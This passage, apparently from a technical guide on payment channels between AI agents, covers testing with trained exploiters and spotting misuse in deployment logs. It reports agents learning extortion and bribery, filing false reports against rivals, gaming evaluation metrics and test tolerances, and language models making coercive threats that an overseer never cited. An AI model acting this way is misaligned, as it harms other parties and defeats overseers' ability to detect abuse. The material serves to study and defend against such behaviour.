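Twenty runs per condition are enough to tell most rows of the table apart, but not to measure the share precisely. Dividing the earlier margin of ±0.64, for 20 runs and a standard deviation of 1, by the possible gain of 3 gives about ±21 percentage points. Reducing this to ±10 points would take about 90 runs per condition, even if $W_{\text{best}}$ and the denominator were known exactly.

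Checking 8 conditions for each of 4 recipients makes 32 comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction for them requires about 2.6 times as many runs to keep the same margin. Tewolde and colleagues repeated each match-up three times, which was enough to compare mechanisms on average, but they warn that results for individual match-ups may not be statistically significant. A designer needs those individual results to find one badly treated recipient.

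Testing with only a few training runs can miss rare abuses. If extortion emerges in 5 percent of runs, there is a 36 percent chance that it won't appear in any of 20 runs, and a 66 percent chance that it won't appear in any of 8, the number Ye and Steinhardt used per setting. Training exploiters is usually a better use of compute than waiting for ordinary givers to discover extortion.

### Agents that learn to exploit the metric

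Agents can learn to raise any score that influences training. Suppose the designer tries hundreds of channel settings and keeps the one that preserves the largest share of the gain. Extorted cleaning and paid cleaning both score 100 percent, so the search would not favor settings that prevent extortion.

A giver can also improve its score by making the baseline worse. In the earlier protection-money case, A strikes B every round when there is no channel, so $W_{\text{none}}$ is −5. With the channel, B pays A to stop, which brings the total to 0. The share kept is

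$$\frac{0-(-5)}{3-(-5)} = 62.5\%$$

although the channel has only ended harm that A was causing. With a passive A in the baseline, the share is 0.

A giver can also learn to exploit a test's tolerance. If the test flags only losses above 0.5, a giver that trains against it can take 0.49 from each of ten recipients. The designer should report the sum of the losses as well as the largest one, and keep some tests out of training. Several entrants in the Concordia contest reported that their agents scored much higher on the published scenarios than on the 14 held-out ones.

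### From small games to language models

Small games are better for rejecting a set of restrictions than for approving one. If a simple learner can get around a rule in a game with three actions, a language model with more options probably can too. But a rule that works in the small game may fail against a model that can write messages, invent pretexts or make agreements elsewhere.

Results do not transfer reliably between language models either. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) repeats its protocol on two models because negotiation results can change with the model and the software around it. Results also depend on the environment. Ye and Steinhardt's fine-tuned agents filed many false reports when they competed for customers, but mostly accurate ones when they shared a fishery, where stopping overfishing helped them too.

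The last round of tests should use the same models, tools and instructions as the deployed channel. The designer should repeat this round whenever an owner changes a model, and train new exploiters each time, because the old ones learned the weaknesses of the previous model.

### Signs of misuse in a deployed channel

After deployment, the operator can no longer retrain all the agents to get a clean baseline and has to rely more on logs. The signs below justify a closer look, but each can have a harmless cause.

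| Sign in the logs | Possible misuse | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Members who pay an enforcer receive lower fines | Bribes for leniency | Fines for members with equal contributions |
| Pay falls while the work continues | Exploitation of a recipient that has stopped adapting or lost its alternatives | Whether pay still covers the cost of the work |
| Large promises or deposits never lead to a payment | A commitment that supports a threat | What the giver would do if the recipient refused |
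| Many payments fall just below the cap | Installments or intermediaries | Everything the recipient's owner receives |
| Bystanders lose after payments for harmless acts | A disguised bribe | Similar periods without those payments |
| Strikes or hostile messages follow refusals | Extortion | How often they follow compliance |
| One agent files many reports that evaluators reject | False accusations against rivals | The agent's record over time |

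Steady total earnings do not rule out misuse. In Baltaji and Varshney's experiment, disclosure barely changed group earnings when Luna leaders were responsible for both their own and the group's earnings. But those leaders tripled their own contributions, and their fines fell by 31 percent. The operator should also watch for bribery spreading. With a scripted briber in the Luna groups, disclosure increased the other members' offers by a factor of 9 to 16.

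Asking recipients why they complied may not reveal coercion. In the approval tasks in *Inter-Agent Influence*, most models that used coercion made explicit threats, yet the overseer never gave a threat as its reason for approving. The operator can instead adapt the earlier refusal test by having some recipients refuse at random where a refusal can do little damage, and compensating them for any punishment.

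Automatic penalties would often fall on honest agents. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is a bribe, and a detector catches 90 percent of bribes but also flags 1 percent of honest payments. Only about 8 percent of the flagged payments would be bribes. The operator should hold a flagged payment and investigate it before fining anyone.
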